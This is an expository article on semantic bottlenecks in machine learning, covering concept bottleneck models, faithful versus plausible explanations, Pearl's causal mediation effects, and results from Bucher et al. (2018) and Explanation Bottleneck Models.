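# Semantic bottlenecks: making a prediction depend on readable text or concepts

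## What is a semantic bottleneck?

A semantic bottleneck is a point in a machine-learning system where all the information used for the final prediction must be in a form people can read, such as a caption, a list of answered questions, scores for named concepts or written reasoning. Without one, a neural network that labels photographs works with thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and anyone who wants to know why it produced a label has to infer the reason.

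Suppose a system is given a photograph of a giraffe. One program writes the caption "a tall animal with brown patches standing beside a tree". Another answers a few questions about the photograph, which are whether the animal has a long neck (yes), what it is eating (leaves), and whether it is indoors (no). A last program receives only the caption and the answers, as text, without the photograph, and outputs the label "giraffe".

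The describer is the part of the system that turns the input into readable form, and here it comprises the caption writer and the question answerer. Its output is the intermediate state, which the predictor turns into a prediction. The word "bottleneck" is used because information about the photograph can reach the predictor only through the intermediate state. An intermediate state is sufficient if the predictor can reach the prediction from it without the input. If the describer had missed the neck and the patches, the predictor would have had only an animal, a tree and some leaves to work from. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) shows a real case, also with a giraffe, in which the system's caption and answers were true of the photograph but not sufficient to yield the label.

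The describer is usually a neural network as opaque as any other, so a bottleneck lets readers inspect only the second half of the system. They can see that the label came from a text containing the words "brown patches", but not what in the photograph led the describer to write them.

### Explanations written after the prediction

In a different kind of system, an image classifier labels the same photograph "giraffe" directly from the pixels. A text generator then receives the photograph and the label and writes, "This is a giraffe because it has a long neck and brown patches." The bottleneck system could print the same label and sentence, so a user who saw only their outputs could not tell the two systems apart.

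An intervention, which is a change made by hand while the input stays fixed, can show the difference between a bottleneck and a justification. If someone edits the bottleneck's text to say that the animal has a short neck and black and white stripes, the predictor may well change its output from "giraffe" to "zebra". The same edit to a justification leaves the label as "giraffe", because the classifier had already chosen it before the justification was written.

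In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that justifies its predictions for photographs of 200 species of North American birds. An image network predicted the species, and a language network used both the image features and the predicted species to write the justification. Their example for a western grebe cites its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. They explain that a captioning system given only the image might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow, and that knowing the species can correct this because a red eye is more likely for that bird. So some of the apparent evidence for the predicted species may be in the sentence because the language network was given that species.

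The sentences would also have been a poor basis for labelling. During training, the team used a separate text-only classifier to reward sentences that revealed the species, but this classifier was not used to produce the label. It identified the right species for 22 percent of the human-written sentences in the validation set, while the system's image network was 84 percent accurate on photographs. The team suspected that many of the human descriptions fitted several species, as "a white bird with grey wings" would.

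This is consistent with what Hendricks and colleagues claimed. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. But a generator that receives the label can learn to list features typical of the species whether or not they are visible, so its sentence may describe a beak the bird does not have. Two years later, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Grounding Visual Explanations*. They drew 100 candidate sentences, searched the image for each phrase, and kept a fluent sentence whose phrases matched the image well. This makes the sentence more likely to be true of the bird, but the classifier still never receives it.

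### Text, concepts and passages

Free text is the least constrained form an intermediate state can take. It includes captions, answered questions, and the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought. Nobody has to decide beforehand what the text may contain, so it can include details that no designer foresaw. However, any information that isn't put into words is lost. *Reading Is Believing* (2024), a study of image classifiers that use text in this way, presents experiments to dispute what it describes as the general opinion that this loss makes them less accurate than ordinary image classifiers.

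A semantic bottleneck can use scores for a fixed list of named concepts. The describer scores every photograph on the same concepts (long neck 0.97, patches 0.91, hooves 0.60, stripes 0.03), and the predictor computes a label from the scores. A network built this way is called a concept bottleneck model. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the usual construction, in which one layer has a single unit for each concept, the classifier takes its input from that layer, and the training data must include labels for both the concepts and the task. Because the list is fixed, a reader can compare the giraffe's scores with a zebra's concept by concept. But somebody has to choose the concepts, and a feature missing from the list has no score of its own.

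When the input is text, the describer can select part of it. Suppose the input is a keeper's report instead of the photograph. The describer picks out the sentence about an animal eating leaves from the top of an acacia and passes only that sentence to the predictor. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) calls such a passage a rationale and requires it to be short and to be enough on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text.

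The 2016 method trained the selecting part and the predicting part together, which proved difficult. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained them separately in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They used one model to score the importance of each word in a document, selected a passage based on the high scores, and then trained and ran a separate predictor on the selected passages alone. They kept about 30 percent of the text from film reviews of about 700 words. The importance scores can come from any method, even one that misrepresents the scoring model's own reasons, because they are used only to choose the passage, and anything the predictor uses from the document must be in that passage.

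### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that the giraffe systems illustrate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They credit the distinction to Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then explains another component's decision. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The bird system is similar, although it was trained on descriptions, which gave no reasons.

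The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters when someone acts on an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, and that the judge could not detect the problem by reading more closely. Anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

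A semantic bottleneck avoids this difficulty because its guarantee comes from how the parts connect, not from anyone's impression of the text. Jain and colleagues describe their passages as faithful "by construction", since the predictor had no other text available. But they use "faithful" in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Jain and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it reflects the information the model used, however complicated the way the model combined it. The giraffe's caption and answers meet this standard. A reader can see from them what information the label was based on, but not whether the neck or the leaves decided it, or whether the predictor has learned some odd association between trees and giraffes. The text may also contain more information about the photograph than a reader recognizes, a problem called leakage.

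The narrower guarantee also fails if the parts are not connected as claimed. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention, the weights that a network computes over the parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as readable explanations of the network's predictions until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on the practice.

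Evaluating a semantic bottleneck requires checking what else reaches the predictor. The system in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) writes an explanation of an image and then classifies the image, and the paper presents the explanation as the reason for the prediction. But the classifier also receives image embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the picture. This design follows earlier models that used such embeddings to make up for concepts missing from the list. The embeddings form a direct path, a route by which the input reaches the predictor without passing through the intermediate state. While that path is open, readers can't tell from the text how much of the label came directly from the picture. The paper also tries a classifier that receives only text, which closes the path.

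### Where the term comes from

The practice of putting a layer of nameable things between the image and the label is older than the term "semantic bottleneck". *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) aimed to recognise kinds of object for which there were no training photographs, and used 50 classes of animal and 85 attributes. A system can learn properties such as shape and colour from other images, and can then identify an unfamiliar animal from a human-supplied description of its properties.

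*Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) ran 200 detectors for objects such as sailboats, water and sky over each image, then gave their responses to a simple linear classifier, which named the scene. On a set of indoor scenes, this reached 37.6 percent accuracy, against 26 percent for the earlier result it was compared with. Each response belongs to a named object, a position and a scale, but one image produces tens of thousands of responses, far too many to read through. The main purpose was to improve classification.

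Bucher and colleagues used "semantic bottleneck" in 2018 for a point in a system where natural language alone represents the image. In their system, that text was a caption and ten questions with their answers. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, used the same name for a layer of concepts inside an image network, placed so that all later results depend on it. Their networks labelled street scenes from scores for parts and materials such as torso, wheel and metal. They chose the concepts beforehand because a network that finds its own might find ones that people don't understand. The 2019 paper cites *Object Bank* as a related idea but not the 2018 paper, so the two groups may have arrived at the name separately.

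Some researchers were building models that people could interpret, while others left the model as it was and justified its output, as the bird system did. Bucher and colleagues wanted a readable text on which the prediction "causally relies", which would both justify the output and make the prediction process easier to interpret. They also wanted to use the text to spot likely errors. Someone who sees the caption "a cow beside a fence" under a photograph of a giraffe can expect the predicted label to be wrong without checking the correct one, and a program might learn to do the same. Predicting such errors is called failure prognosis, and withholding the suspect predictions is called rejection. Bucher and colleagues judged their explanations by how well the text exposed wrong predictions.

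That test measures whether the text is useful for spotting errors, and an unfaithful explanation can be useful in that way too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each decision by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. The case for the 2018 system's faithfulness therefore has to rest on the predictor having no access to the image.

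## Why does it matter that the text causes the prediction?

The argument that a semantic bottleneck is faithful rests on how its parts connect, which a causal graph shows. In the graph, X is the photograph, Z is the intermediate state, and Y is the label the system predicts, whether or not it is correct. An arrow means that the system uses the first item to compute the second. A bottleneck has the graph X → Z → Y. A system with a direct path also has an arrow from X to Y. If a system labels the photograph first and justifies the label afterwards, arrows run from X and Y to Z but none leaves Z, so editing the justification cannot change the label.

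### How much of the effect passes through the text?

When a direct path is open, the photograph can affect the label through that path, through the text, or through both. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to separate the two effects. In one of his examples, hiring discrimination, an applicant's sex can affect an employer's decision directly, or indirectly through the applicant's qualifications. He quotes a question about the direct effect from an American court ruling: would the employer have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same"?

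The same definitions apply to the giraffe system. Suppose someone swaps a photograph without a giraffe for a photograph of one.

- The total effect is the change in the probability of the label "giraffe" when the describer writes a new text for the new photograph, as it normally would.
- The natural direct effect is the change when the predictor receives the new photograph with the old text.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the predictor receives the old photograph with the new text.

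Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which the experimenter measures by holding the text at one chosen wording for both photographs. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no choice of wording can remove the arrow from X to Y.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Pearl (2014) points out in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that nobody can rerun history to see how the same person would have responded under other conditions. Software is easier to study because an experimenter can run the same predictor on the same photograph many times, with a different text each time.

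Suppose the describer never errs, so its text describes a giraffe exactly when the photograph shows one. The predictor receives both the photograph and the text. It outputs "giraffe" with probability 0.9 when both show a giraffe, 0.8 when only the photograph does, 0.2 when only the text does, and 0.1 when neither does. The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The direct effect, from changing only the photograph, is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The indirect effect, from changing only the text, is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Someone who reads the text to find out why the system said "giraffe" therefore sees only one eighth of the photograph's effect.

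Now suppose the builders close the direct path and train a new predictor, which outputs "giraffe" with probability 0.9 when the text describes one and 0.1 when it does not. The direct effect is now zero, and the full 0.8 difference in probability passes through the text. The old and new systems still behave identically on ordinary photographs, because the describer never errs and the text always matches the photograph. The only ways to tell the systems apart are to deliberately mismatch the photograph and the text or to inspect the code.

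The old predictor's direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect only because neither input changes the other's influence. The table adds two predictors in which one input does change the other's influence. The first four columns of numbers give the probability of the label "giraffe", depending on which inputs show a giraffe.

| Predictor | Both | Photograph only | Text only | Neither | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
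|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses mostly the photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Needs both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Receives the text alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The predictor that needs both inputs has neither a direct nor an indirect effect, although the photograph affects its output. Pearl describes a similar patient, who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug and benefits from the drug only if aspirin is present. For such cases, Pearl suggests subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. This difference is the part of the response that would disappear without the go-between, whereas the indirect effect is the part that the go-between could produce by itself. The difference is 0.8 for the predictor that needs both inputs and zero for the predictor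 that needs either one.

In the giraffe system, this difference is the drop in probability that an experimenter would observe after editing a giraffe photograph's text to describe something else. With the predictor that needs only one of the two inputs to indicate a giraffe, that edit changes nothing, but adding a giraffe to the text for an empty field raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. An experimenter who edits in only one direction can therefore miss a large influence.

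### What closing the direct path guarantees

In a bottleneck, once someone knows the text, seeing the photograph doesn't help them guess which label the predictor will output. The prediction Y is independent of the photograph X given the text Z, so P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z).

A limit on information follows from this, known as the data-processing inequality:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The prediction can carry no more information about the photograph than the text does. Suppose half the photographs show giraffes and half show zebras, and the describer writes "an animal beside a tree" for all of them. The text then carries zero bits about the species, and no predictor that sees only the text can be right more than half the time on average.

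Most describers lose only some of the information. Suppose instead that half the photographs show a giraffe and the describer is right about this 95 percent of the time. Identifying which photographs show a giraffe takes one bit per photograph, and the text carries about 0.71 bits. If the predictor is the one in the last row of the table, its label carries about 0.42 bits, because the predictor adds its own errors to the describer's. The total effect also falls, from 0.8 to 0.72.

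The inequality holds for any intermediate representation, readable or not. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) applies it to a design in which a frozen network compresses a prompt and a second component repeatedly processes the result. If the frozen network discards information needed for the answer, no number of repetitions will recover it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that an output computed from an intermediate representation alone can carry no more information about the true label than that representation does. The predictor may still contribute general knowledge, such as that tall patched animals with long necks are giraffes, but it cannot add facts about this particular photograph.

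A direct path can exist even when both the independence and the inequality hold. In the example with the infallible describer, the text is enough to tell whether the photograph shows a giraffe. The old predictor's outputs on ordinary photographs therefore satisfy both conditions for giraffes, even though most of the effect bypasses the text.

### From cause to explanation

The argument that a bottleneck's text is a faithful explanation has four steps:

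1. The predictor receives only the text.
2. So photographs with identical text get identical predictions.
3. A reader takes from the text the content that the predictor uses.
4. So the text states the grounds of the prediction.

An engineer can check the code to confirm that the predictor receives only the text. If so, identical texts get identical predictions, or identical probabilities if the predictor has a random element. But no arrangement of components can guarantee the claim about the reader, because that claim concerns a person as well as a program.

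In the hiring example, Pearl considers a rule against asking applicants their sex. The rule would leave only the indirect effect of sex on hiring, provided the employer has no other indication of an applicant's sex. An application that names a girls' school would give such an indication. Leakage causes the same problem in a bottleneck, because the text can convey information that it doesn't state.

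The concern applies to concept scores too. In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) argue that a bottleneck's variables causally mediate the prediction because all information about the input must pass through them. They also warn that a concept's numerical score can carry details of the input unrelated to the concept, especially when the describer and the predictor learn together. For example, the difference between scores of 0.97 and 0.93 for "long neck" might reflect something other than the neck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states a condition that would rule this out: given the concept's true value, the score should carry no further information about the input. Ordinary concept bottleneck models have no mechanism to enforce this condition.

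Selected passages can carry hidden signals through their position. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a model whose selecting part computes the label and marks it by choosing words from the beginning or the end of the document. The predictor could then recover the label from the words' positions without using their meaning. They call this a Trojan explanation. When they gave a classifier only the positions of the words that the 2016 rationale method had selected from film reviews, it scored 69 at predicting that method's decisions, against 50 for random guessing. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the predictor could have used the positions.

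### Three hard cases

The argument can also fail without leakage. A describer might identify giraffes by the dry grass behind them and then write a stock description that mentions a long neck and brown patches. The predictor receives only this text and uses the neck and patches, as a reader would expect. Every premise is true, but the grass determined the label, and the text does not mention grass. The argument fails because "the grounds of the prediction" could mean the predictor's grounds or those of the whole system, and the premises support a conclusion only about the predictor.

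Jacovi and Goldberg call the equivalent in passage selection a dominant selector. In their invented example, a film reviewer found a history of Iran interesting and was "only disappointed" that it was so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative, mainly because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews. But its builders trained the selecting part to imitate passages chosen by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it sends "disappointed" to the predictor instead. That word is equally good evidence of the label, because the selecting part picks it in such a review only after "Iran" has shifted the classification to negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, although the explanation contains neither word.

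Editing the intermediate state would not reveal the problem with this system, because the predictor does depend on "disappointed". An experimenter would have to change the input, such as the country in the review or the grass in the photograph, and see whether the label changes.

The risk is smaller when the describer has never been trained on the labels. Bucher and colleagues trained their caption writer and question answerer separately from the labelling task, so that training did not push either one to compute the label first. But they trained the question selector jointly with the text encoder used for labelling, and the choice of questions can also reflect a label.

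In another hard case, the predictor uses only one word of the text. It receives "a tall animal with brown patches standing beside a tree" and outputs "giraffe" because the caption contains "patches". A reader would probably credit the height as well. The text does contain the reason for the prediction, but it also contains details that played no part, and the reader cannot tell which is which. Intervening on the text is a good way to find out, because deleting "patches" changes the label and replacing "tall" with "short" does not.

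*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts two measures from Pearl. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying a chain of reasoning would turn a wrong answer into the right one. The probability of necessity applies to a single step, and is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if that step were replaced with a faulty one and the model continued from there. The paper's method uses these ideas to remove steps that the right answer does not need. With Qwen-2.5-72B on a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.3 without reducing accuracy.

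A text can be sufficient for an answer even if most of its steps are unnecessary. This does not show that the model disregarded those steps when it had them. The model also had access to the question throughout, so "sufficient" here means sufficient together with the question, whereas a bottleneck requires the text to be sufficient on its own.

The last hard case is a predictor whose rule is opaque. Bucher and colleagues' system used a network to turn the caption and answers back into 512 numbers before predicting the label. When "long neck" is followed by "giraffe", the network may be relying on an odd association with the tree, though a reader would naturally assume that it connects the two as a person would.

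Some recent work tries to define what counts as understanding the rule. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a requirement called inference equivariance. If the input is translated into terms a person uses and the person applies their own rule to it, the result should match the system's translated output for every possible input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) extends this to systems with concepts, where the person's understanding has to match both the concepts and the rule that maps them to the label. This demanding requirement is close to a formal version of the premise about the reader.

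The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking every one soon becomes impossible. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* proves that a shorter check exists only if the task can pass through a smaller set of concepts without loss and those concepts translate soundly into the reader's. For example, a person could record the label for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, but not for every possible caption.

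### Sufficient, sensitive or a mirror

People who call a text faithful may mean any of three things. The first is that the prediction can be made from the text alone. The second is that relevant changes to the text change the prediction. The third is that the text matches the system's internal computation, so the steps or reasons it gives must be the ones that produced the output.

The predictors in the table show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. When the describer never errs, its text is always sufficient in principle, since someone could train a new predictor to label from it. But the predictor that relies mostly on the photograph is barely sensitive to that text, and editing it lowers the probability of "giraffe" only from 0.9 to 0.8. The predictor that needs both inputs is highly sensitive to the text, but gives "giraffe" a probability of at most 0.1 from the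 text alone. The describer that recognises giraffes by the grass can write text that is sufficient and that affects the prediction, but doesn't reflect how the system works.

Authors do not always say which claim they mean. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studies language models that write a checklist or other structure and then decide with both the structure and the original input available. It defines faithfulness by sensitivity, calling a model faithful if the decision causally depends on the structure, and tests this by editing the structure so that a different decision becomes correct. *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness by mirroring, calling an answer faithful only if the computation described in the text causally produced it. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second.

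There is a good case for settling for sufficiency and sensitivity, and Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) make it explicitly in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They train a language model to answer from its written reasoning with the question removed. They require that the reasoning alone be enough for the answer and that damaging the reasoning make the answer worse, but they do not require a record of the model's entire internal process. Researchers can test both requirements by running the model, but they have no such test for mirroring. *SIFT* concedes that faithfulness in its sense is not directly observable. Researchers can only approximate it, for example by planting a decisive clue and checking whether the text leaves it out, or by having experts audit the reasoning.

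A complete record of a large network's computation would be useless to most readers. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) argues that a person can understand one step of a process, at a suitable level of description, without retracing the earlier steps. It gives the example of someone who works out what a thermostat does without knowing any electronics. On this view, the step from text to label is worth making clear even if the step from photograph to text remains opaque.

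The reply is that readers assume more than this, and that the form of the explanation encourages them to. Jacovi and Goldberg list what someone might reasonably believe on seeing a selected passage, including that it holds all the information behind the decision and that the system selected it before deciding. They argue that systems of this kind don't guarantee that any of these beliefs is true, particularly when the part that selects the passage and the part that predicts from it have both learned from the task's labels. They propose a system without the bottleneck, which first predicts from the full document and then selects a passage as evidence for that prediction, so that readers have less reason to mistake the passage for the whole basis of the decision.

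The gap matters when someone contests a decision. They may object that the selected passage does not support the outcome. If the text is sufficient for the prediction and the prediction is sensitive to it, they have a specific text to dispute. But they may also object that the system used something it should not have, such as the country in the film review. If the describer already used the country when selecting the passage, the passage will not contain evidence of that.

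Answering that second kind of objection requires examining how the text was produced. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on language models' explanations of their own answers. Existing measures check whether the output changes when someone edits a supposed cause, or whether the explanation mentions what it should. The paper argues that none of them checks whether the real cause influenced the computation that wrote the explanation.

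How much of this a reader needs depends on their question. They can check whether a wrong caption would have led to a wrong label by editing the caption and running the predictor again. But to predict whether the system would recognise a giraffe standing in snow, they would need to know whether it relies on grass to recognise giraffes.

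## How can an image be replaced by text before it is classified?

A caption alone is often too vague to classify an image from. Bucher and colleagues note that captioning systems tend to write similar captions for photographs that share one object but differ in other ways. Their 2018 system therefore adds ten questions and answers to the caption, choosing the questions separately for each photograph, and passes the combined text to the classifier.

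### A caption and ten questions

The system processes a photograph in five steps:

1. A captioning network turns the photograph into 512 numbers and writes a sentence from them, one word at a time.
2. A question generator combines the numbers for the photograph with those for the caption and writes a first question.
3. A visual question-answering model, which answers free-form questions about images, receives the photograph, the question and an average of any earlier questions and answers. It writes an answer.
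4. The question generator takes in that question and answer and writes the next question, until there are ten pairs.
5. An encoder reads the caption and the ten pairs in order and compresses them into 512 new numbers, from which a classifier predicts the labels.

The first four steps make up the describer, which uses the photograph throughout. The predictor is the fifth step, and it receives only text.

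Each question depends on the earlier answers, so if one answer mentions an animal, the next question can be about what the animal is eating. But the question generator also has access to the photograph, so a question can give information whatever the answer is. The predictor can infer from "What is the giraffe eating?" that there is probably a giraffe. Of the dialogues for classification, 88 percent contained the name of at least one object class. A reader can see these names too, but they make the classifier's task partly one of spotting the right word.

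Bucher and colleagues trained the system on Visual Dialog, a dataset built on photographs of everyday scenes from the MS COCO collection. For each photograph, people wrote one caption, and a dialogue of ten questions and answers to help someone pick the photograph out of a pool.

Training had two phases. In the first, the captioner and the question answerer learned separately to reproduce the human captions and answers. In the second, the question generator and the text encoder learned together. The question generator first learned to imitate the human questions. The team then trained it only on how well the system did its task, so that it would generate the most useful questions.

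The questions depended on whether the system was trained to label photographs or to find ones with similar content. The word "eating" appeared in 39 percent of the labelling dialogues and 28 percent of the search dialogues, and the team points out that it can hint at food labels. "How many" appeared in 39 percent of the labelling dialogues but 81 percent of the search dialogues, where the number of objects helps to tell scenes apart. The question generator also wasted some of its ten turns repeating questions.

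The paper is inconsistent about whether the describer was trained separately from the task. It introduces the captioner and the question answerer as "trained independently of the main tasks", but its description of the experiments says the team fine-tuned both on those tasks. Separate training would help prevent the describer from choosing a label before describing the image, and fine-tuning weakens that protection.

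### How much accuracy did the text cost?

The classification task used 80 object categories, such as kinds of animal and vehicle, and a photograph could have several labels. Bucher and colleagues scored the system by mean average precision. For one label, such as "giraffe", the system ranks all the test photographs by its estimate of how likely each is to contain a giraffe. Suppose only three do, and they come first, third and fourth. The fraction of photographs ranked so far that contain a giraffe is 1/1 at the first giraffe, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average precision for "giraffe" is the average of these fractions, about 0.81. Averaging over all 80 labels gives the mean average precision, which the table shows as a percentage.

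| What the classifier receives | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Ten generated question-answer pairs | 49.9 |
| Generated caption and pairs | 56.0 |
| Generated caption, pairs and image features | 64.2 |
| Human-written caption and dialogue | 72.2 |

The image features came from VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Replacing them with the generated caption and dialogue lowered the score by 5.1 points. Asking the questions raised the score by 4.4 points compared with using the caption alone.

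Giving the classifier both the text and the image features produced the best result of any automatic version, 3.1 points above the image features alone. The text can't add information about the photograph, but it can put what is there in a form that is easier for the classifier to use. The describer had also been trained on over a million human questions and answers, which the image-only classifier had not. However, the image features in this version reach the classifier directly, so the text is no longer a bottleneck.

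In the last row, people wrote the caption and the dialogue, and the score was 16.2 points higher than with generated text in the same format. A caption and ten answered questions can therefore hold much more of the information the classifier needs than the describer included. Most of the loss came from the describer's errors and omissions.

The people who wrote the text had seen the photographs, and they recognise objects far better than VGG-19, an image network from 2014. The same row therefore does not show that text is better than images for classification. A better image network would raise the score of 61.1, and a better captioner would raise the score of 56.0.

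Even with human-written text, the system scored well below 100. Some of the remaining errors must come from objects that nobody mentioned, since a person describing a kitchen may not list every spoon. Others may come from the predictor misreading a text that did contain the answer, but the scores do not show how many errors each cause produced.

### Searching for similar photographs

The same design did better at image search than at classification. *Beyond instance-level image retrieval* (Gordo and Larlus, 2017) had defined a search task of finding scenes with the same meaning as a given photograph. Most earlier research was on finding other photographs of the same object, such as a particular building.

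Bucher and colleagues adopted their scoring method, which treats two photographs as similar if their human-written captions use the same words, with rarer words counting for more. A search scores high when it ranks the most similar photographs near the top, and 100 would mean the best possible order. The table gives the scores for the first 8, 32 and 128 results. The last column is an area-under-the-curve score covering every list length from 1 to 128, not an average of the other columns.

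| What the search uses | First 8 | First 32 | First 128 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 47.6 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 72.7 |
| Image features and generated caption | 57.0 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Generated caption | 55.1 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Ten generated question-answer pairs | 45.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 | 71.9 |
| Generated caption and pairs | 59.3 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 79.9 |

The paper reports a gain of 10 percent in its introduction and 4.8 percent in its results. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons in the table. The bottleneck scored 7.2 points more than image features alone, a relative improvement of about 10 percent, and 4.8 points more than the method that used both image features and a generated caption.

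Fine-tuning the question answerer for search raised the score for the ten pairs alone from 65.7 to 71.9 on the last measure. This is the clearest sign that departing from separate training affected the results.

The search scores favour text, though. Photographs count as similar if their human captions are similar, and training also rewarded the system for matching those caption similarities. A detail that people rarely mention, such as the angle of the light, hardly affects the score even if the image features capture it well. So the gain shows that the text predicts well what people would write about a scene, but not that it preserves everything in the scene.

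### Training the describer through the labels

Most image collections have labels but no human-written descriptions, so a describer cannot learn from them the way the 2018 captioner did. Yamaguchi and Nishida's *Explanation Bottleneck Models* starts with a model that can already write captions and trains it further using only the labels. The smaller version uses BLIP, a captioning model from 2022. An image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, a text decoder writes a description from them, and a classifier uses the description to predict the label.

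End-to-end training uses errors in the predicted label to adjust all three parts at once. If mentioning the colour of a bird's beak improves predictions, the decoder should learn to mention it.

A system that turns an image into words before classifying it is hard to train as a whole. Training makes small adjustments to a network and follows their effect on the error, but a small adjustment usually leaves the chosen word unchanged, and otherwise switches it abruptly to another. Yamaguchi and Nishida address this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. During training, the decoder passes on a weighted mixture of possible words, with some random noise, instead of a single word. The mixture changes smoothly, so the effect of small adjustments on the error can be followed. The mixtures become more like single words as training goes on, and the finished system writes ordinary text.

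A more serious problem is that the system can label images correctly without producing readable descriptions. When Yamaguchi and Nishida trained it on the labels alone, the text became meaningless. The decoder produced a row of 2s for a photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher and repeated the word "when" for a lynx.

The collapse of the text was hard to detect from the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, the system with collapsed text was 66.6 percent accurate, slightly better than the 65.2 percent of an ordinary image classifier built from the same BLIP encoder. The classifier in this version also received the photograph's image embeddings, so it could do well even if the text was useless.

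The remedy is called explanation distillation. Yamaguchi and Nishida keep a frozen copy of the original decoder, which training cannot change, and have it write a reference caption for each photograph. They then penalise the decoder they are training if it would be unlikely to write the same caption. For each photograph, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

L = L_label − λ log p(reference caption | photograph)

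L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong label, p is the probability that the decoder being trained gives to the reference caption, and λ sets how much the caption matters. When λ is zero, training uses only the label penalty and the text collapses. A higher λ keeps the text closer to the original captions.

On a dataset of car models, accuracy rose from 86.6 percent at λ = 0 to 89.5 percent at λ = 0.1, then fell to 87.6 percent at λ = 1. The text kept getting more fluent as λ increased, as measured by how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict it. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tried penalising changes to the network's internal weights instead of changes to its captions. This gave lower accuracy and text that matched the photographs poorly, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text go together.

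With distillation, the text became more specific to the task while remaining readable. The original captioner described the flycatcher only as a bird on a wire fence, while the trained decoder described it as small, green and yellow. But the penalty only keeps the decoder's text close to what the original captioner would have written. It does not test whether the added details are true or whether the classifier uses them.

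### With and without the image

In the main version of the system, the classifier receives image embeddings as well as text, so information from the image can reach it without passing through the text. Yamaguchi and Nishida also trained versions with a text-only classifier, and tried both arrangements with LLaVA, a larger model that connects an image encoder to a language model. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly. The LLaVA figures are for version 1.6 with the Vicuna language model.

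| System | Aircraft | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier (BLIP encoder) | 77.9 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 65.2 |
| BLIP, text and image | 74.1 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 67.8 |
| BLIP, text only | 24.4 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA, text and image | 82.1 | 84.9 | 93.9 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA, text only | 68.6 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 73.7 |

With BLIP, performance fell by 50 to 62 points when the direct path from image to label was closed. The descriptions were fluent and related to the photographs, but they fell far short of what was needed to predict the label. A reader who saw "a small green and yellow bird" beside a correct species name could easily have believed the description was enough to identify the bird.

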